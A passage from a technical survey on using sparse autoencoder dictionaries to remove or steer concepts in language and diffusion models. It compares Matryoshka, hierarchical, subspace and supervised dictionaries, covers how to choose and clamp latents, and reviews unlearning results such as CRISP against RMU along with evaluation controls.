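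Chanin and colleagues conclude in *Feature Hedging* that Matryoshka training reduces absorption but increases hedging. This means fewer incomplete edits, but more edits that also affect other features.

Absorption makes the parent latent's encoder subtract the child's strength from its reading, while hedging makes it add some. Chanin and colleagues therefore multiply each level's loss by a weight $\beta_m$ and look for a value at which the two effects cancel. A weight of zero on every inner level gives an ordinary SAE, and a weight of one on every level gives a standard Matryoshka SAE. On synthetic data with one parent and three children, an inner weight of 0.25 produced almost perfect latents.

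On Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues used five levels, from 128 to 32,768 latents, and set each level's weight to a fixed multiple of the next larger level's. A multiple of about 0.75, which gives the innermost level a weight of 0.32, did better than either extreme on TPP, sparse probing and splitting, and absorption stayed low. But SCR was better at higher multiples. They could not explain why TPP and SCR, which are meant to measure the same thing, gave different results, and Chanin's later audit gives little reason to trust either score here.

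Bussmann and colleagues recommended equal weights after finding that lighter inner levels did worse on absorption and SCR. Heavier inner levels will always score better on absorption because it doesn't measure hedging, so this result isn't strong evidence against a lower weight. There may also be no ideal weight. Chanin and colleagues show that one weight per level can't always balance every feature at once, and they suggest learning a separate weight for each latent.

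Nesting doesn't make a dictionary reproducible either. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nothing in the loss guarantees that another training run, or a different level of sparsity, will produce the same latents.

### Gemma Scope 2

Google DeepMind used Matryoshka training for its second public collection of dictionaries, Gemma Scope 2, released on 19 December 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). The collection covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, *Gemma Scope 2*, 2025). According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the developers used a version of the Matryoshka loss because it is known to reduce absorption. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), which tests these dictionaries, also describes them as JumpReLU SAEs with an added Matryoshka loss.

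Dvořák's absorption tests and Chanin's audit used the original Gemma Scope, which predates this training method, so their numbers may not carry over to Gemma 3. The general latents in the new collection should have fewer gaps, but an editor should check whether ablating one also damages its special cases.

For four layers of each model, Gemma Scope 2 still offers a choice of several widths (up to a million latents) and several values of L0.

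### Child latents that depend on a parent

A Matryoshka dictionary is still a flat list. Nothing in it records that "corgi" belongs under "dog". Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, build the relationship into the dictionary. Each general latent has a small SAE of its own, called an expert, which runs only when the general latent fires:

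$$\hat a = \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{top } k} \Big( z_j\,d_j + \Pi_j^{\text{up}}\,\text{SAE}_j\big(\Pi_j^{\text{down}} a\big) \Big).$$

The first term is the general latent's usual contribution. In the second term, $\Pi_j^{\text{down}}$ maps the activation into a space of a few dimensions, the expert picks one of its 16 or 64 latents, and $\Pi_j^{\text{up}}$ maps the result back. The idea is that a model represents a corgi as "dog" plus whatever distinguishes corgis from other dogs. In one trained dictionary, a general latent for marriage, which also fired on Serbian and Hindi wedding words, had child latents for divorce, engagement and marriage itself.

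Muchane and colleagues trained these dictionaries on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, taken from Wikipedia articles in several languages. The dictionaries reconstructed the activations better than ordinary TopK dictionaries at every size shown, with little extra computation. Some improvement is expected, because each active parent adds another active latent.

The design would give an editor two options. Subtracting only $z_j\,d_j$ removes "dog" and leaves what distinguishes a corgi, while switching the parent off before its expert runs removes both. But the first edit is complete only if the parent latent carries the whole "dog" direction, which the architecture doesn't guarantee. The parent has to fire whenever its child does, but it can fire weakly while the expert supplies the rest, which is partial absorption. The training loss discourages this by adding the reconstruction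 error of the general latents alone, with a weight of 0.1, which makes it a two-level Matryoshka loss with a lightly weighted inner level. A general latent outside the family could also learn to detect corgis and absorb them.

### Blocks of several directions

Nested dictionaries help when a concept divides into narrower kinds, but not with a concept such as the day of the week, which GPT-2 seems to represent in a plane.

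Suppose a feature is equally likely to point in any direction in a plane, only one latent fires at a time, and the error must stay below 10% of the feature's length. Each latent then covers an arc of about 11.5°, so the dictionary needs 32 of them. For an error below 1%, it needs 315. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* proves more generally that, for a feature of $d$ dimensions and length $t$, keeping the error to at most $\varepsilon$ with one latent at a time requires a number of latents that grows at least as fast as $(t/\varepsilon)^{d-1}$.

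Allowing more latents to fire at once would solve this, since two axes are enough to describe any point in a plane. But the usual sparsity penalty discourages it, just as it favours one latent for "blue square" over separate latents for "blue" and "square". The paper proves that the pair of axes is not a minimum of the training loss.

The paper's alternative, SASA, makes a block of directions the basic unit. Each block has an encoder $E_k$ and a decoder $D_k$ with several columns. The blocks with the longest readings $E_k a$ stay on, and the rest are set to zero. The loss is

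$$\lVert a - \hat a \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_k \lVert D_k E_k \rVert_*,$$

where the norm in the second term is the sum of a matrix's singular values. This pushes a block to use no more dimensions than it needs. Since there is no penalty on individual coordinates within a block, dividing a feature among blocks no longer saves anything. For a single feature in isolation, the paper proves that the best solution puts all of it in one block, provided that the block is large enough and $\lambda$ is small enough.

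Absorption on the first-letter task fell in both models tested:

| Model | Measure | Ordinary SAE | SASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Mean absorption | 37.2% | 6.6% |
| GPT-2 | Full absorption | 49.6% | 4.7% |
| Mistral-7B | Mean absorption | 24.0% | 18.3% |
| Mistral-7B | Full absorption | 23.3% | 11.9% |

These comparisons used ordinary SAEs that other researchers had trained on about twice as much text. When the SASA researchers trained every design themselves on the same GPT-2 data, mean absorption was 4.6% for SASA and 11.4% for TopK, the best of the five others. That is still a clear improvement, though smaller than the one in the first row. The comparison didn't include Matryoshka, so it doesn't show whether SASA or Matryoshka absorbs less. A block of several directions can also respond to a wider range of inputs than a single latent, so it may have fewer gaps simply because it is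 broader. Ablating it would then remove more.

Earlier researchers had found that GPT-2's time concepts were split across 35 latents: 9 for days, 16 for months and 10 for years. SASA had one block of six directions that fired on all of these and on seasons. To remove time altogether, ablating that block is much simpler than finding 35 latents. But an editor who wants to remove days and keep months would have to find the right directions inside the block, and the paper acknowledges that SASA doesn't identify them. The block may also miss some of what GPT-2 represents about time. In the paper, capturing 90% of the variation in GPT-2's activations for these concepts took 14 dimensions, more than six directions can span, although some of that variation may have nothing to do with time.

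### Concepts as curved surfaces

A flat block may contain a curved concept. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* found that Llama-3.1-8B's activations for concepts that vary continuously, such as age, temperature and colour, lay close to smooth curves or surfaces, which the paper calls manifolds. Colours formed a bowl, with hue varying around it. Moving an activation gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday" changed the probabilities of the model's answers smoothly, so the model seems to use this arrangement.

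The paper distinguishes three ways in which a dictionary can represent a manifold. In capture, a small, fixed group of latents spans the space around the manifold, and the same latents fire at every point. In tiling, different latents each cover a small region. In dilution, many redundant latents fire at each point, some selective and some not. On synthetic data, dictionaries came closest to capture with about four active latents and did worse with fewer or more. Dictionaries for real language models mostly showed dilution.

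This affects what an ablation does. If the days lie on a circle around the origin and one latent points at Wednesday, zeroing that latent moves Wednesday's activation to the centre of the circle, which is equally far from every day. Such an activation may never have occurred in the model before, and its effect could be hard to predict. To replace Wednesday with Thursday, an editor would do better to move the activation along the circle. To remove the day of the week entirely, it's enough to remove the plane that contains the circle, which a SASA block could supply.

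The paper suggests that manifolds also explain why dictionaries trained with different seeds disagree, since there are many equally good ways to tile a circle. This fits the experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues, in which each run chose different directions within the same plane. Neither result establishes that most concepts are curved, and the paper treats its model of superimposed manifolds as a working assumption.

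### Fixing the boundary with labels

Someone who already knows which concept to remove can define its boundary during training. Researchers have mostly tried this on diffusion models, which generate an image from a text prompt by removing noise in many small steps. They usually test on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 20 kinds of object and 50 artistic styles, and compare their results with SAeUron, which trains an ordinary SAE without labels and then searches for the latents to suppress.

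Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *SAEmnesia*, start from such an SAE and assign each concept the single latent that responds most selectively to it. They then continue training with an extra loss, which includes $-\log \sigma(v_c)$ when a concept $c$ is present. Here $v_c$ is the input to that concept's latent, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. This term is small only if the latent responds strongly. Another term penalizes object latents that rise and fall together with style latents. The concept labels come from the prompts that produced the images.

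Cassano and colleagues remove a concept by multiplying its latent by a negative number, which is closer to clamping than to ablation. They use one latent per concept, so they only have to try seven strengths. SAeUron also requires choosing how many latents to suppress, from 1 to 30, which makes 7 × 30 = 210 combinations.

The extra loss strengthens the assigned latent but doesn't directly stop other latents from carrying the concept. Cassano and colleagues show that a classifier using only the assigned latent recognises objects about as well as one using all the latents. The assigned latent therefore contains enough information to identify the object, but other latents may contain some too. When the researchers removed nine objects in succession, removal succeeded 92.4% of the time, compared with 64% for SAeUron. Accuracy on everything they wanted to keep was only 60.9%, though this was higher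 than SAeUron's 48.4%.

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning*, let a concept use several latents and instead train the dictionary to keep different concepts apart. Their method, SAEParate, summarises each image's latent activity as a vector $u_i$ of length one and adds the loss

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{j \in P(i)} \log \frac{\exp(u_i \cdot u_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(u_i \cdot u_k/\tau)},$$

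where $P(i)$ is the set of other examples with the same label as example $i$, and $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss separates concepts. The loss falls when examples of one concept have similar patterns of latents and examples of different concepts don't. Kim and colleagues also add a layer to the encoder. In a smaller test, the new loss raised the average score from 84.1% to 90.2% without the extra layer and to 95.2% with it, while the layer alone lowered it to 80.6%.

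The scores for removing objects, in per cent, are:

| Method | Scores from | Target removed | Other objects kept | Styles kept | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | Cassano and colleagues | 87.2 | 85.6 | 74.1 | 82.3 |
| SAeUron | Kim and colleagues | 78.8 | 95.5 | 95.6 | 90.0 |
| SAEmnesia | Both | 94.7 | 91.4 | 88.5 | 91.5 |
| SAEParate | Kim and colleagues | 95.2 | 95.9 | 94.3 | 95.1 |

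SAEmnesia leads SAeUron by 9.2 points on the scores Cassano and colleagues obtained by running SAeUron's public code, but by only 1.6 points on those Kim and colleagues list. SAEmnesia removes targets more reliably in both cases, but whether it preserves other concepts better depends on which baseline is right. Kim and colleagues report averages over styles and objects of 94.0 for SAeUron, 94.9 for SAEmnesia and 97.1 for SAEParate. Labels are also not the only way to get a good score, since SalUn, which edits the model's weights and uses no dictionary, averages 94.3 on objects.

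### Concepts that cross

Style and object cross in the same way as colour and shape, because any object can appear in any style. UnlearnCanvas includes a test of this, in which a method has to remove one combination, such as dogs in cartoon style, and keep other cartoons and other dogs. Kim and colleagues report these scores, in per cent:

| Method | Combination removed | Same style, other objects | Same object, other styles | Unrelated images | Average |
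|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 63.0 | 17.0 | 75.8 | 71.9 | 56.9 |
| SAEmnesia | 81.0 | 59.6 | 11.2 | 54.6 | 51.6 |
| SAEParate | 94.1 | 93.5 | 91.7 | 98.8 | 94.5 |

SAEmnesia mostly removed dogs in every style, as one would expect from a dictionary with one latent for dogs and another for cartoons. Similarly, the six-latent dictionary of colours and shapes can't remove only blue squares. Cassano and colleagues didn't design SAEmnesia for this task, and Kim and colleagues had to adapt it.

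SAEParate did so well partly because Kim and colleagues changed its labels. For this test, they labelled each combination of style and object as a separate concept and pushed combinations apart hardest when they shared a style or an object. In effect, they trained the equivalent of the nine-latent dictionary for a task that needed it. They trained with different labels for removing whole styles or whole objects. Supervision therefore lets the editor choose the level of detail before training instead of after, but it doesn't produce a dictionary that suits every level.

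Hierarchical dictionaries are less suited to concepts that fall under two broader ones, because each child latent belongs to exactly one parent. "Tennis racket" must go under "tennis" or "racket", or appear under both. If it appears under both, an editor who switches off "tennis" and its expert will leave the other copy in place. Matryoshka dictionaries avoid this problem because they rank latents from general to specific without assigning parents. Bussmann and colleagues traced latents across ordinary dictionaries of increasing size and found that some had several parents. They kept only the closest parent to make their diagram readable.

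A Matryoshka dictionary can learn "blue" and "square" rather than "blue square" if its inner level is the right size. An inner level of six latents can reconstruct all nine coloured shapes with three colours and three shapes, but not with six of the nine combinations. With nine or more latents, all the combinations fit, and each coloured shape needs only one active latent instead of two. Nobody knows the right size for the concepts in a language model, so the developer still has to choose widths for the inner levels.

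Labels give the most control, but only over concepts that someone has labeled. SAEmnesia's 70 concepts are all the objects and styles in the benchmark, and Cassano and colleagues expect difficulties with 20,000 or more. For a concept that wasn't in the training labels, they suggest retraining or searching the existing latents for the best match, as one would with an ordinary dictionary. When Kim and colleagues trained SAEParate on only half of the styles, it still improved the removal of the rest, so some of the separation carries over to new concepts of the same kind.

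Supervised dictionaries therefore suit a fixed list, such as the characters a copyright holder wants removed. They suit a subject like dangerous pathogens less well, because the list will never be complete. A Matryoshka dictionary is the safer starting point for such a subject, since its general latents should also fire on pathogens that nobody listed. The editor would still have to test for hedging, for instance by checking whether ablating the general latent also damages the model's knowledge of harmless microbes.

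## Making the edit and checking what else changed

An edit starts with two sets of text, a forget set that contains the target concept and a retain set that doesn't. The editor uses them to rank latents and decide how many to change and how strongly. The retain set largely determines how broad the edit will be, because a latent counts as specific to the target only if it stays largely inactive on that text.

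### Texts to forget and texts to keep

Farrell and colleagues took their forget set from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, and used Wikipedia articles as the retain set. Few of those articles are about biology, so a latent for natural selection can look specific to hazardous biology.

*CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) used 5,000 research abstracts on expert-level virology as the forget set and 5,000 on general biology as the retain set. A general biology latent fires on both sets, so it drops out of the ranking. An editor should similarly fill the retain set with text about the concepts closest to the target, plus some ordinary text.

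When the target is narrow, the retain data must match the forget data even more closely. *Neuralyzing the Trace* removes what a model knows about individual authors in TOFU, a benchmark of fictional authors. The authors to retain come from the same generator and share the same style and question format, so they differ from the authors to forget in little except the facts. The method also paraphrases each forget text several times while keeping names, dates and titles fixed, which helps to separate the facts from their wording.

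For images, the background can distort the ranking. *ESSI* therefore uses a segmentation model to outline the target object and ranks latents only by their activity inside the outlines.

Some examples must stay out of the search for settings. Ashuach and colleagues split their multiple-choice questions in half, using one half to choose settings and the other for the final scores.

### Ranking the latents

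Farrell and colleagues first discarded every latent that fired on more than about 1% of retain tokens, then sorted the rest by how often they fired on the forget set.

CRISP, the method of Ashuach and colleagues, applies two tests. It keeps the $k$ latents with the largest difference between the number of forget tokens and the number of retain tokens on which they fire. From these, it drops any whose total activation on the forget set is less than three times that on the retain set. In this invented example, the two sets are the same size:

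| Latent | Forget tokens | Retain tokens | Difference | Activation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific prose | 5,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 1.25 |
| Viruses | 1,200 | 200 | 1,000 | 7.5 |
| One rare name | 30 | 0 | 30 | Very large |

The second test removes the latent for scientific prose. The latent for the rare name is the most specific of the three, but its difference is too small to reach the top $k$. Farrell and colleagues' ranking also favours latents that fire often, so both rankings will tend to miss absorbing latents, and an editor has to look for those separately.

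### How many latents to change

Farrell and colleagues tried changing 10, 20 and 50 latents in a dictionary of 16,000 for gemma-2-2b-it. Changing 10 worked best, because it raised the model's loss on ordinary web text the least for the same drop in hazardous-biology accuracy. The number of latents changed made no clear difference to accuracy on unrelated subjects.

The best number of latents to edit can depend on the model and the topic. In CRISP, the best $k$ for biology was 30 per layer across six layers for Gemma-2-2B, and 10 per layer across thirteen layers for Llama-3.1-8B. For cybersecurity it was 50, the largest value tried, for both models. These values are upper limits, because the ratio test then removes some latents.

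*ESSI* automatically chooses how many latents to edit for each concept. It first trains a classifier on every latent in the dictionary to distinguish parts of the image inside the outline from parts outside. It then looks for the smallest group of top-ranked latents, up to 64, with which a classifier reaches 95% of the first one's accuracy. The search is quick because it generates no images. But a group large enough to detect a concept may not contain all of it, because if two latents carry the same information, the classifier needs only one, while a complete edit has to change both.

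### How strongly to change them

Farrell and colleagues' edits only worked when they set latents to negative values, because zeroing them, the natural starting point, was too weak. They found that clamping each active latent to the same negative value removed about as much as multiplying its activation by a negative number, with fewer side effects.

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, got much larger effects from zeroing. Ablating a single latent in Gemma-2 cut the probability of the correct answer to a factual question by about 60%, roughly three times the effect of ablating one neuron. They ranked latents by activation on the facts being tested, whereas Farrell and colleagues zeroed one fixed biology latent in one layer. Chen and colleagues also ran the model on the edited reconstruction instead of the original activation, which may account for some of the drop.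 *Neuralyzing the Trace* found that substituting the reconstruction worsened performance on retained text even with no latents removed.

An editor can also vary the strength with the input. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, published at EACL 2026, calls its version attenuation via posterior probabilities (APP). For each latent, it estimates how likely an activation $x$ is under each of several labelled concepts, then computes the probability that $x$ came from the target concept $c$:

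$$P(c \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid c)}{\sum_m p(x \mid c_m)}, \qquad x' = \big(1 - P(c \mid x)\big)\,x.$$

Suppose an activation has density 0.08 under the target concept and 0.01, 0.005 and 0.005 under three other concepts. The probability of the target concept is $0.08/0.10 = 0.8$, so APP keeps 20% of the activation.

The paper compared partial suppression with full masking, which zeroes the latents most active on the target concept. Each method's score was the fall in accuracy on the target concept minus the average fall on the other concepts, or the same calculation using the model's confidence instead of its accuracy. Partial suppression scored better than full masking in most cases, and APP increased perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, less than any other method tested.

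The paper also made the same edits on the model's own neurons, without a dictionary:

| Edit | Comparisons in which the dictionary did better |
|---|---|
| AURA, another partial method | 40 of 40 |
| APP | 38 of 40 |
| Full masking | 19 of 40 |

With full masking, the dictionary had no advantage over plain neurons. Selecting latents by how active they were on the target probably contributed, because a latent that is very active on the target can be just as active on everything else. In the narrower dictionary, all four parts of speech shared about 18% of their 80 most active latents. Ranking latents by how much more active they are on the forget set than on a retain set would exclude most of these.

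APP has two weaknesses. It ignores activations more than 2.5 standard deviations from the target's average, where it can't estimate densities reliably, so the strongest examples of the target can pass unchanged. It also assumes all the concepts are equally common. If the target in the example made up only 1% of the text and the other three shared the rest equally, the probability would be about 0.11 instead of 0.8, and APP should keep 89% of the activation instead of 20%. An editor can correct the second weakness by weighting each density by how common the concept is.

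*ESSI* sets the strength with a second classifier, trained on the raw activations so that it can detect the concept even in latents that the edit doesn't touch. It chooses the weakest setting at which this classifier still detects the concept in at most 5% of the places where it did before. The alternative is to generate images at several strengths and keep the best. *ESSI* reports both for 20 kinds of object, along with SAeUron, which ranks latents in a similar way but chooses their number and the strength together, by generating images for many combinations:

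| Method and choice of strength | Object removed | Other objects kept | Styles kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ESSI*, automatic | 67.6% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| *ESSI*, by generating images | 82.7% | 99.5% | 98.5% |
| SAeUron, by generating images | 93.7% | 98.3% | 96.9% |

With the automatic setting, the object was still recognisable in almost a third of the finished images. The classifier checks only the edited layer, and later layers or the text prompt can bring the concept back. For some objects, even the strongest setting allowed may have missed the 5% target. A classifier like this is therefore useful for a first guess at the strength, but the editor should adjust that guess using the model's outputs.

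Automatic selection needs roughly 1/9,000 as much computation as SAeUron. Adding the search by image generation removes more, but raises the computation to about one-eighth of SAeUron's.

### Training the suppression into the weights

All the edits so far run alongside the model and leave its weights unchanged, so anyone who has the weights can switch the edit off. CRISP instead trains the model to keep the chosen latents' activations low on the forget set. It adds small trainable matrices to the early layers, a technique called LoRA, and combines three losses. The first penalises the chosen latents' activations on forget texts. The second keeps the model's activations on retain texts close to the original ones. The third does the same for 20 harmless sentences about the target subject, to preserve fluent writing.

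Ashuach and colleagues compared CRISP with RMU, which trains the model to push its activations on forget texts towards a random direction and uses no dictionary. They tried 200 settings for each method. These are the results for biology, in per cent except for fluency, which a language model scored from 0 to 2:

| Model | Version | Hazardous biology | General biology | All subjects | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
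| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 68.3 | 76.8 | 61.2 | 1.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RMU | 34.5 | 67.8 | 59.5 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CRISP | 30.9 | 74.1 | 60.3 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Original | 55.3 | 55.3 | 46.3 | 1.07 |
| Gemma-2-2B | RMU | 27.8 | 48.8 | 42.8 | 0.76 |
| Gemma-2-2B | CRISP | 29.7 | 54.5 | 46.3 | 0.92 |

CRISP brings accuracy on hazardous biology fairly close to the 25% expected from random guessing. It loses at most 2.7 points on general biology, where RMU loses 6.5 to 9. This is the best evidence so far that a dictionary can help to protect knowledge closely related to the target. But when the target was knowledge of Harry Potter, RMU had the better overall score on Llama (58.0 against 53.8), although CRISP scored higher on Gemma.

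The training loss depends only on what the dictionary detects, so the model could learn to represent the same knowledge in a form that the chosen latents miss. Low scores on the questions make this less likely but don't rule it out. Ashuach and colleagues acknowledge that traces may remain and leave it to future work to try to recover the knowledge.

### Testing the target, its relatives and everything else

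A correct answer to a multiple-choice question may be a guess. The unedited gemma-2b-it answered 560 of the 1,273 hazardous-biology questions correctly, and guessing alone would give about 318. Farrell and colleagues therefore tested their edits only on the 172 questions that it answered correctly with the options in all 24 possible orders. If an edit removes the relevant knowledge, the model should be reduced to guessing and be wrong in about 18 of the 24 orders. Clamping latent 9163 made it wrong in 19 orders of the bat question, but for other latents and questions the number ranged from 2 to 24, so testing a single order could have suggested complete success or complete failure.

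An edit can also lower accuracy by damaging how the model answers questions. After RMU, gemma-2b-it chose option A on 62% of the questions, compared with 25% before. An editor should check how often the model picks each letter and ask it some questions that require a written answer.

Subjects closely related to the edited one need a separate test. On Llama, RMU lowered scores by 1.7 points across all subjects but by 9 points on general biology. A broad test would have shown little of that damage because few of its questions are about biology.

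The test of general ability should include free writing as well as questions. CRISP lowered Llama's accuracy across all subjects by less than a point, but its fluency score on biology prompts fell from 1.24 to 0.77. At similar levels of removal, Farrell and colleagues' edit harmed performance on unrelated multiple-choice questions more than RMU did, but harmed the prediction of ordinary web text less.

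Two controls help interpret the results. One is to run the model with the dictionary attached but no latents changed, which shows any damage caused by the reconstruction. The other is to make the same-sized change to random latents that are active on the same text. If this works as well as the original edit, that edit probably works by disrupting the model. When Farrell and colleagues tried this control for the bat question, some random latents had no effect, and others changed the answer but caused large side effects.

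### Signs of the wrong granularity

| What goes wrong | Further check | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concept returns in rare wordings | The chosen latents don't fire there | Too few latents, or missing absorbing ones | Search those cases for other latents |
| The concept returns in rare wordings | The chosen latents fire | Too weak an edit | Increase the strength |
| Neighbouring concepts degrade | The chosen latents fire on the neighbours | Latents too coarse | Add the neighbours to the retain set and rank again |
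| Writing loses fluency on the target subject | Ordinary text is unaffected | Too strong an edit | Reduce the strength |
| Writing loses fluency everywhere | The chosen latents fire on ordinary text | Too many latents | Remove the least specific ones |

When the concept returns, an editor should check whether the latents fire before changing anything else. If none of them fires on an input, increasing the strength will only do more damage elsewhere. The editor should test paraphrases, translations, abbreviations and uncommon names that were not used in the search to find such inputs.

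Damage to neighbouring concepts often comes from latents that combine two subjects. Two of the latents that CRISP selected in Gemma-2-2B had descriptions unrelated to biology, but the one described as being about flowers also fired on text about viruses, and the one described as being about financial crises also fired on text about poisonings and terrorist attacks. Suppressing either latent could affect both of its subjects. If ranking the latents again with a better retain set leaves too few, the editor can edit the shared ones less strongly, as APP does, or subtract only the component along the concept's direction.

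A wider dictionary may also separate the subjects. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* measured how distinct each latent's activations were for different concepts, on a scale from 0 to 1. For four categories of news, the average was 0.37 for the model's own neurons, 0.65 for a dictionary of 16,000 latents and 0.71 for one of 65,000. The gain from extra width was modest, and a wider dictionary usually has more absorbing latents to find.

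Possibly no ordinary dictionary is fine enough for a very narrow target. In the model tested for *Neuralyzing the Trace*, the three main directions of background text carried about 329 times as much energy as the three main directions left in the forget texts after removing that background. Ordinary training is therefore unlikely to give one author a latent. The paper's method, SCALPEL, adds a loss that makes the codes for different versions of the same target similar to each other and different from the codes for retained text. The edit can use only latents from the part of the dictionary trained for this contrast. Across three families of models, SCALPEL removed authors more selectively than ordinary SAEs and was competitive with RMU. However, it requires training a new dictionary, and it leaves the knowledge in the weights.

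Loss of fluency is the easiest sign to notice, but it can mean either that the edit is too strong or that the group contains latents that don't belong. The editor should change one thing at a time, starting with the strength because that is quicker to test. If ordinary text improves only when the strength is so low that the target returns, the problem is the choice of latents. Removing latents from the group one at a time and repeating the test will show which ones cause the damage.

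### Methods that need no dictionary

An editor with a forget set and a retain set could skip the dictionary and compute the average activation on each. Subtracting the retain average from the forget average gives the difference of means, a direction that points from ordinary text towards the target concept. Adding this direction to an activation promotes the concept, and subtracting the activation's component along this direction suppresses it.

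This doesn't avoid the problem of granularity. In the earlier two-dimensional example, a French contract has the activation $(4, 6)$, with French on the first axis and legal language on the second. Suppose that every forget text is a French contract, while half of the retain texts are English contracts at $(0, 6)$ and half are English novels at $(0, 0)$. The difference of means is

$$(4, 6) - (0, 3) = (4, 3),$$

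which has the direction $(0.8, 0.6)$. This is exactly the direction of the mixed latent in dictionary B. Removing it from an English contract gives about $(-2.9, 3.8)$, although the contract contained no French. If all the retain texts are English contracts, the difference is $(4, 0)$ and the edit is clean. Here the examples determine the granularity instead of the dictionary.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared such methods on 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. Most of the methods learned each concept from 144 labelled examples. The first test measured how well each method detected the concept in new text, including text that used a related word in a different sense. The score is the chance that a method ranks a random text with the concept above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The second test measured how well each method steered the model to include the concept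 in its answers. A language model rated the answers from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of these ratings, which penalises failure on any of them.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, a trained change confined to a few directions | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
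| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

SAEs did poorly on both the detection and steering tests. Choosing the latent with labelled examples almost closed the gap in detection but didn't help steering. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection and among the worst for steering, so a direction that works well for detecting a concept may work poorly for editing. Anyone who plans to subtract a concept's direction should therefore try the difference of means as well as the probe.

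Wu and colleagues took their concepts from automatic descriptions of the latents, and they acknowledge that shallow descriptions account for some of the SAEs' poor results. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) followed up on this in *Steering LLMs?* using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts by topic. They looked for latents in Gemma-2-9B that fired on posts with a particular tag. For each site, they kept the 50 best-matching pairs of latent and tag and chose a steering strength for each pair. On several sites, these latents steered about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, although prompting still did better. Dictionaries with a low L0 had no clear advantage.

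The improvement is real, but the two studies tested different things. Wu and colleagues started with a concept and measured how well a method could produce it. Jørgensen and Hansen searched for the best-matching pairs of latent and topic, so they tested the concepts that the dictionary represented most clearly. Latents from their search also steered better than random ones when both kept their original descriptions, so the selection mattered as well as the labels. Their result shows that some latents steer well, but not that an editor with a particular concept in mind will find one that does.

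Both studies also test adding a concept, which can take fewer latents than removing it. For removal, RMU did at least as well as Farrell and colleagues' edit on multiple-choice questions, but CRISP usually beat RMU.

### Random dictionaries

If a dictionary's latents correspond to real features, it should be much better for editing than one with random directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on Gemma-2-2B with dictionaries of about 74,000 latents. In some, they fixed the encoder or the decoder at its random starting values and trained the rest. In a "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move, but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. They scored the dictionaries on RAVEL, the test that changes the country of Paris but not its language:

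| Dictionary | RAVEL score |
|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.72–0.74 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.73, and up to 0.78 at a higher L0 |
| Random encoder | 0.63 |
| Random decoder | 0.57–0.62 |

The soft-frozen dictionary matched the trained one, while the fully random decoders did clearly worse. But the soft-frozen directions are less random than the name suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that point, which is roughly the cosine between latent 6510 and the "starts with S" probe. Training could therefore have given these latents much useful content.

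Even so, 0.57 to 0.62 is a high score for random directions. RAVEL trains a mask to choose which latents to exchange, and with 32 random directions for every dimension of the activation, training can probably find a combination that works. An editor who ablates ten latents has far less freedom. When Chen and colleagues ablated random directions, the probability of the correct fact fell by 5% or less, compared with 73–78% for SAE latents. Korznikov and colleagues present their result as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs in general. It therefore helps to run the intended edit with a frozen dictionary too. If the frozen dictionary does as well as the trained one, the edit's success is not evidence that the trained dictionary found the concept.

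### When a dictionary is worth using

An editor who has good labelled examples and only wants to change the model's behaviour should begin with prompting, fine-tuning or the difference of means. These methods take fewer resources, and a dictionary is worth adding only if it does better on the same tests. A rare target is another reason not to start with a dictionary. On synthetic data with features of very different frequencies, Korznikov and colleagues found that three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, and nearly all of those recovered were among the most common.

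A dictionary is most useful when nobody knows beforehand what to remove. Marks and colleagues' profession classifier had learned gender by accident, and a person could discover this by reading the latents that influenced it. To compute a difference of means, someone would have had to suspect gender first and label examples of it.

A dictionary can also help when the examples can't separate two concepts. If the only French texts are contracts and there are no English contracts to compare them with, the difference of means will mix French with legal language. A dictionary trained on much broader text may have a separate latent for French.

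A dictionary lets the editor inspect an edit before making it, by checking what else activates each latent in the group. If one also responds to flowers, for example, the editor can remove it from the group or add texts about flowers to the tests. A difference of means doesn't allow this check because it is a single list of numbers with no parts to interpret separately.
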